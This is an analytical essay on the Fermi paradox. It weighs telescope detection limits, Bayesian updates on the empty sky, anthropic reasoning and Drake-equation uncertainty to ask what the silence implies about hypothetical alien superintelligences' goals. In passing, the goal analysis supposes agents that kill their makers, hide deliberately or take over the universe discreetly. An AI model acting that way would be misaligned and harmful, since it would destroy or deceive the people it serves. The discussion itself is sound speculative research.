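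Machines would be harder to find on asteroids. Even large telescopes see most asteroids as points of light, and spacecraft have photographed very few up close, so a machine much larger than 10 metres could sit on almost any of them unnoticed. We would have to detect a free-floating machine by the sunlight it reflects, which weakens roughly with the fourth power of distance because the light travels out and back. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can see objects as faint as about magnitude 24.5 in a single image. An object that reflects a tenth of the light falling on it would have to be about 200 metres wide to be seen in the asteroid belt, and about 80 kilometres wide at 40 times Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond Neptune.

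Armstrong and Sandberg's largest replicating machine, at 500 tonnes, would be about 10 metres wide if it were as dense as water. In the asteroid belt it would be 400 times too faint for Rubin to see, and beyond Neptune about 70 million times too faint. If it were dormant, sunlight would warm it about as much as the rocks around it, so an infrared telescope could not easily distinguish it from them.

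Some searches would cost less than visiting every asteroid. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes watching for brief flashes of sunlight from flat surfaces at or beyond geosynchronous orbit, where fewer human satellites could be mistaken for probes. This could find a shiny object near Earth, but not a dark or buried one. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* proposes searching a cubic metre of lunar soil for the drifting specks of alloy that Crawford thinks even hidden aliens might be unable to contain.

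### No evidence and no ability to detect

Haqq-Misra distinguishes whether a trace lies somewhere we can observe from whether we would recognise it there. A failed search can leave both questions open. He uses the example of TRAPPIST-1 e, a planet about 40 light years away. JWST could detect large amounts of certain industrial gases in its air, but no existing or planned telescope could detect a belt of satellites like Earth's around it. Both traces would be in a place we can observe, but we would learn almost nothing from failing to find satellites there.

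Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. If a search would detect a certain kind of trace with probability *d*, and gives no false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the trace is there by

1 − *d*.

For a typical galaxy in Curtis and colleagues' sample, *d* is 112/129 for a warm swarm that absorbs a quarter of the starlight. Finding nothing lowers the odds of such a swarm, relative to no swarm, by a factor of about 7.6. For a swarm that absorbs 5%, *d* is 19/129, and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.17.

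Engineering on a large scale would also give us many chances to find it. If the agent had put detectable swarms around one star in a million, scattered evenly through the galaxy, Project Hephaistos should have had about five in its sample. The chance of having none would be e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If the agent has enclosed just one star, the chance that the sample missed it is 99.998%, so the search hardly changes the odds that such an agent exists. The same is true of a cold machine 10 metres wide on an unvisited asteroid, because we would almost certainly have missed it.

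| Trace | Strength of the limits | What we could still have missed | What would tighten the limit most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-scale heat | Strong for warm swarms that take a quarter or more of the starlight; weak for cold ones | 4–5% of the light of a quiet galaxy, or about 20% of a spiral's; more below 100 K or near an active black hole | Far-infrared measurements with PRIMA, and the full model applied to millions of galaxies |
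| Star-scale heat | Strong against warm swarms around many stars; very weak against a single one | About one hundred-thousandth of a nearby Sun-like star's light, 0.2% at 650 light years, or 8% for a red dwarf at that distance | JWST images of the remaining candidates, especially I, and sharper infrared surveys of more stars |
| Signals | Moderate for powerful, constant beacons aimed at us; very weak for anything else | Brief signals, narrow beams that miss Earth, and leakage like our own | The Square Kilometre Array, and repeated or continuous watching of the same stars |
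| Nearby artefacts | Strong for kilometre-scale structures on the surfaces of the Moon and Mars; very weak for small probes | About 1 metre in the open on the Moon and more if buried; 200 metres afloat in the asteroid belt; 80 kilometres beyond Neptune | A systematic check of lunar images, close-up surveys of asteroids, and a search of lunar soil for debris |

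## How far the silence tells the candidate goals apart

A failed search lowers the odds of a trace according to how likely the search was to find it. The same rule applies to goals, because an agent that covers the galaxy with solar collectors is much easier to see than one that wants a tonne of paperclips. If the agent exists and we haven't seen it, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | exists, unseen) ∝ P(goal | exists) × P(unseen | goal).

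The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability we gave the goal before considering the silence. The second is the chance that an agent with that goal would escape our notice. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we divide each product by the sum of all the products to get probabilities.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody knows the right priors and chances, so the ones below are made up, only to show how the rule works. "Stealth" covers any agent that hides for safety, whatever its reason for wanting to survive. An agent that kills its creators and then stops counts as "bounded".

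| Goal | Prior | Chance of being unseen | Product | Probability given the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 2% |
| Stealth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 31% |
| Non-interference | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 17% |
| Bounded | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.140 | 49% |

Non-interference gets only 0.5 because some superintelligences that protect life would still use lifeless stars. The open-ended goal started as the most probable and ends up much less probable than the others.

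The products add up to 0.286, which is the chance that an agent of unknown goal would go unseen. If there is no agent, we are certain to see none. Someone who gave existence an even chance beforehand should now give it

(0.5 × 0.286) / (0.5 × 0.286 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.22.

So the silence makes quiet goals more likely among agents that might exist, and also makes it less likely that any agent exists. The two effects can pull a single hypothesis in opposite directions:

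| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No such agent | 50% | 78% |
| An agent with an open-ended goal | 30% | 0.5% |
| A stealthy agent | 5% | 7% |
| An agent that won't interfere | 5% | 4% |
| An agent with a bounded goal | 10% | 11% |

If we assume that the agent exists, the silence raises the probability that its goal is non-interference from 10% to 17%. Without that assumption, the silence slightly lowers the probability that an agent with that goal exists. Supporters of the zoo hypothesis who cite the silence as evidence may be using the first result to argue that such an agent exists.

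### Changing the numbers

Each row of the next table changes only one input. The last column again starts from an even chance that the agent exists.

| Change | Open-ended | Stealth | Non-interference | Bounded | Agent exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 31% | 17% | 49% | 22% |
| Open-ended agents go unseen 10% of the time | 18% | 26% | 15% | 41% | 25% |
| Open-ended agents go unseen half the time | 52% | 16% | 9% | 24% | 37% |
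| Open-ended prior of 0.9, the others reduced in proportion | 11% | 28% | 16% | 44% | 7% |
| Stealth and bounded priors swapped | 2% | 59% | 16% | 23% | 23% |
| A 20% chance that we would miss any agent at all | 29% | 21% | 14% | 35% | 30% |

The open-ended goal becomes less likely in every row. With the original chances of being unseen, its prior must be above about 98.6% for it to remain more likely than not. Existence also becomes less likely in every row, as it must unless every possible agent would be perfectly invisible. Changing the starting probability of existence affects only the last column.

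The order of the quiet goals is much less secure. Swapping two priors would put stealth ahead of bounded goals, because a superintelligence with either goal is about equally likely to go unseen. The silence shifts the odds between stealth and an open-ended goal by a factor of 90, but between stealth and non-interference by a factor of only 1.8, and between stealth and a bounded goal by less than 1.3. Our ranking of the quiet goals therefore comes almost entirely from our priors.

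The third row matters to anyone who agrees with Armstrong and Sandberg that an agent could take over the universe discreetly with little extra effort. If half of all expanders did so, the silence would be only weak evidence against expansion.

The last row uses a distinction from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. A search can fail by itself, for instance because a telescope was pointing the wrong way, and enough independent searches make up for that. But all our searches might fail for the same reason, such as a mistaken idea of what advanced technology looks like, and then repeating them doesn't help. If *p* is the probability of such a shared failure, a chance *u* of being unseen becomes

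*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*.

With *p* at 0.2, the open-ended agent's 0.01 becomes 0.208. We can use 0.01 only if we are about 99% sure that we understand what we are looking for, so the LessWrong complaint that people are cheeky to think they could detect a superintelligence is partly sensible.

### Where the priors could come from

One starting point is whether the makers succeeded in giving the machine the goal they intended. If they did so with probability *m*, the prior for any goal is

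*m* × (share of makers who would choose it) + (1 − *m*) × (share of failures that produce it).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all makers would choose an open-ended goal and 15% would choose non-interference, while 80% of failures produce something open-ended and none produces non-interference. The priors for the two goals are then 0.6 and 0.1 if *m* is two-thirds, as in the first table, and 0.7 and 0.05 if *m* is one-third. Respect for other life is a complicated goal that an accident is unlikely to produce, so its prior depends heavily on how often makers succeed. The prior for a bounded goal depends on this less, because a machine could end up with a small task by mistake.

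If we gave every possible goal the same prior instead of making such guesses, the answer would depend on how we counted the goals. Suppose we count a separate bounded goal for each number of paperclips from one to a million, and only one goal of making as many as possible. Bounded goals would then be a million times as likely as the unbounded one. If we instead listed every object an agent might want without limit, and counted "finish a fixed task" as a single goal, unbounded goals would be more likely.

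Bostrom suggests that most failures might lead to the same goal. If so, we might assign that goal most of the prior probability for failed machines. But nobody understands the process well enough to say which goal it would be, so we can't yet use the idea to choose between the candidates.

People have invented some of these goals to explain the silence. Sandberg and colleagues complain that writers entertain hypotheses about universal alien motives for this reason, and not because the hypotheses are plausible in their own right. Such a goal predicts the silence very well, but it also tends to depend on several details being true together. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), Brian Lacki's paper on how often intelligent aliens arise, shows how quickly adding conditions lowers a probability. If each condition is independent and has a one-half chance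 of holding, ten hold together with probability one in 1,024, and 100 with probability about 10⁻³⁰.

The same arithmetic applies to a protector of life that also disguises every star it uses. The disguise could raise the chance of being unseen from 0.5 to nearly 1, which at most doubles it. If fewer than a third of protectors would disguise their stars, then given the silence, a protector is still more likely to be undisguised than disguised. The claim that the agent is a disguised protector can never be more probable than the claim that it is a protector, since every disguised protector is also a protector.

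We also have to avoid counting the silence twice, as we would if we gave stealth a high prior because the sky is silent and then multiplied it by 0.9 for the same reason. The priors in the first table are supposed to be what we would have thought before anyone looked. *Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018) updates an initial estimate on the failure of past searches and uses the result as the prior for new ones, which is legitimate because each search counts once.

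### What we could not have observed

Earth's survival may be weaker evidence against agents that destroy young life than it seems, because nobody would be alive to ask the question on a planet that such an agent had sterilised. This also applies to how long Earth has been recognisable as a living planet, which makes the evidence look stronger.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* explains the difficulty with an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. A chemist has an unknown compound and a row of beakers of water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly all the beakers or in almost none, so the chemist can roughly predict the other beakers from one trial. We can't treat life on Earth as such a trial, because if life hadn't arisen here, we wouldn't exist to notice.

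Kipping and Lewis then contrast two inferences that someone might have made before exploring the Solar System. The first is that most planets may have liquid water on their surfaces, since Earth does. That would have been wrong, and the reasoning fails because we needed the water to exist. The second is that other stars may have planets like Neptune, since the Sun does. That turned out to be right, and the inference was fair because our existence doesn't seem to depend on Neptune.

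Earth's survival alone doesn't show whether there are killers that sterilise living planets. Suppose two universes have equally many living planets. In the first, killers in every galaxy sterilise 99% of those planets before intelligence arises. In the second, there are no killers. Everyone who looks around in either universe finds that their own planet has survived.

The discovery is still evidence about our own neighbourhood. If only half the galaxies have killers, about 100 out of every 101 surviving civilisations live in the other half. Our galaxy is then probably safe, even though we have learned nothing about how common killers are. The same reasoning applies to an expander that uses up living planets. Few or no observers would live in its galaxy, so the selection effect doesn't make it plausible that such an expander took over the Milky Way long ago.

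Selection has limits as an explanation for the silence, even for the universe as a whole. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Bostrom and a co-author concluded that natural disasters leaving no survivors are unlikely to happen more often than about once in a billion years. Turchin and Denkenberger think roughly the same limit applies to waves of expanding AI, because many stars formed long before the Sun. Suppose that a wave reaches a typical region once every 100 million years and that no civilisation can arise there afterwards. A region would be about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) more likely to be untouched a billion years before our time than now. Nearly all civilisations would then arise early, and our late date would be very surprising. With one wave every billion years, the factor is only 2.7.

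Distant galaxies resemble Neptune. We could exist whether or not somebody had enclosed the stars of a galaxy 100 million light years away, so long as they hadn't reached us. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, calculates how much of the evidence selection removes. Of all the expanding civilisations whose light has had time to reach us, a share *v*³ would also have had time to arrive, where *v* is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The remaining share,

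1 − *v*³,

would be visible but still on the way. At half the speed of light, that is 87.5% of them. At 90% it is 27%. Unless expanders travel at almost the speed of light, then, the natural look of other galaxies is real evidence that they are rare or hard to see. It bears only indirectly on Coacher's agent, since those galaxies would hold other civilisations' machines. It can lower our prior for open-ended goals, but it could equally mean that few civilisations ever build a superintelligence.

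### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to handle such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Grace used in her argument about AI, you give more weight to possible universes with more observers in your situation.

SSA and SIA lead to different conclusions about the killers. If the universe with killers and the one without seem equally likely at first, they remain so under SSA, because every observer in either one lives on a surviving planet. Under SIA, the universe without killers becomes 100 times as likely as the other, because 100 times as many of its planets produce observers. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore use Earth's survival as evidence against killers.

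Both assumptions have strange consequences. If you draw ball number seven from an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million, you have strong evidence that it holds ten. If you treat your place in the order of human births as the same kind of draw, SSA seems to show that humanity will probably end sooner than you thought. Philosophers call this the Doomsday Argument. SIA cancels this result because it favours long histories with many people by exactly the same factor. But Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds several arguments for SIA flawed or at best inconclusive.

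The standard objection to the self-indication assumption (SIA) is the Presumptuous Philosopher, a thought experiment about a man so sure the universe has many inhabitants that he keeps betting on it as experimental evidence mounts against him. Olson finds SIA easier to use than the self-sampling assumption because he doesn't have to decide which observers count as similar to us, or predict how often life will arise in the far future. But he is uneasy that its predictions hardly depend on the details of astronomy. Using SIA, he calculates that the expected number of visible expanding civilisations is 1/*v*³ − 1, where *v* is their expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, that is seven. He considers that expanders might be invisible or deliberately stealthy, but thinks SIA is the weakest assumption.

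*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) uses SIA to revise estimates of the share *q* of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand between galaxies, and of the speed *v* at which they do it. It starts with extreme uncertainty about how often civilisations like ours arise. SIA then divides the prior probability of each value of *q* by *q*, and that of each value of *v* by *v*³, because more empty space is left for people like us to appear in if fewer civilisations expand or they expand more slowly.

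If you were evenly split between *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.005, SIA would make you 99% confident of the lower figure before you considered any astronomical observations. Olson and Ord show that if *q* is the product of several independent chances, SIA favours lower values of each in the same way. One of those could be the chance that a superintelligence has an open-ended goal. SIA would therefore lower the prior of 0.6 in the first table, though it would also lower the chance that civilisations survive to build such machines.

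A survey that finds no expanders doesn't change the estimate of *q* any further, but it does change the estimate of speed. Olson and Ord imagine someone who, after two convincing lectures, thinks that top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed are equally likely. Under SIA, this person becomes 99.9% sure of the slower speed. A perfect survey that found nobody would return the odds to even, because slow expanders should have been plentiful and easy to see. By their formula, a survey that could detect half of the expanders would lower the 99.9% to 63%. They leave open how far present astronomical data move the odds back toward even. The surveys in the last section would detect heavy use of starlight at warm temperatures, but little else.

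SIA does not favour a waiting agent merely because that agent could run many minds in the far future. Sandberg and colleagues' paper on aestivation suggests that it does, since a civilisation that saves its energy for a colder universe could eventually support far more observers than one that spends it early. But Olson and Ord's calculation shows that, once we include what we know about ourselves, SIA favours universes with more observers in our position. Minds run in the far future are not in our position, and would count only if the waiting agent simulated histories like ours, as the aestivation paper suggests it might.

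### The chance that we are alone

The existence prior of one half was invented for the example. Sandberg and colleagues tried to make a serious estimate for other civilisations. They think the Fermi paradox comes largely from multiplying single best guesses in the Drake equation as though each were certain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a toy case in which nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations on average, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, 21% of the galaxies turn out empty. A few low draws are enough to make civilisations extremely rare, and using only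 the middle values leaves those cases out.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" first draws each factor in the Drake equation at random from published estimates. In 30% of the combinations, the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, *N*, is below one, which the paper treats as roughly the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. It then repeats the calculation with its own ranges for the factors. Most cover a few powers of ten, but the range for the rate at which life begins has a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten around a middle value of one origin per habitable planet. The mean of *N* is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. *N* has a 52% chance of being below one and a 38% chance of being below 10⁻¹⁰, which would leave us alone in the observable universe.

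Finally, they updated these figures on different versions of the silence:

| What we have failed to see | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 52% | 38% |
| A civilisation around any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| A civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| A galaxy-wide civilisation in the G-HAT survey | 66% | 54% |
| Settlers who have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

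The fourth row assumes a 50% chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible and that, if they are, 1% of civilisations would become galaxy-wide. The last row has by far the largest effect, but it assumes that civilisations able to settle the galaxy would do so. We therefore can't use it as evidence against an agent whose goal keeps it at home.

Even the 52% doesn't apply directly to Coacher's agent, because *N* counts civilisations that we could detect at a given time. A galaxy with a low *N* could still contain a hidden machine whose makers died long ago. But most of the very low values of *N* arise because life itself is rare, and life has to arise before anyone can build a hidden machine too.

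Sandberg and colleagues also asked which factors we should revise because of the silence. The median share of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the update, whereas the median lifetime of civilisations at most halved. On their account, the silence is mainly evidence that life seldom starts, and only weak evidence about what happens to civilisations later. If they are right, the silence gives us much less reason to think that superintelligences usually have quiet goals, since a lack of civilisations to build them would explain the empty sky just as well.

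This conclusion depends on the huge uncertainty about the origin of life. Suppose instead that between 1% and 100% of habitable planets develop life, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If we keep the other ranges, the initial chance that *N* is below one falls from 52% to about 20%. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe disappears, because *N* can't fall below 10⁻⁷ even with every factor at its minimum. The method may also be biased toward rare life. The share of planets with life can't exceed one but has no lower limit, so adding uncertainty mostly lowers the estimate.

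The best defence is that nobody has found evidence for a lower limit. Life began early on Earth, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life started early will have observers.

The physicist Max Tegmark reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument, which Sandberg and colleagues summarise. He starts by assuming that the typical distance between civilisations is equally likely to fall within any power of ten. If there is nobody else in our galaxy, distances smaller than the galaxy become unlikely. Only six powers of ten separate the radius of the galaxy from that of the observable universe, but there are unlimited powers of ten beyond that, so our nearest neighbours are probably outside the observable universe.

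In later work, Kipping and Lewis replace the whole Drake equation with the ratio λ of the rate at which technological civilisations appear at each possible site to the rate at which existing ones disappear. Once the two processes balance, the share of sites that are occupied is

*F* = λ / (1 + λ).

If λ could be anything from 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰, with each power of ten equally likely, *F* lies between 1% and 99% only about 7% of the time. The galaxy should therefore be almost full or almost empty. Kipping and Lewis reject a full galaxy because we see no sign of it and because Earth had no technology for most of its history. They also assume that civilisations typically last much less than the age of the universe, so the balance has had time to form.

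Neither part of this argument fits Coacher's agent well. Seeing nobody is only weak evidence against machines that stay quiet, and if those machines last for billions of years, the galaxy may still be filling up with them, with arrivals outnumbering losses. But if it were, every one of them would have to be quiet, and the one-exception objection would apply to them all.
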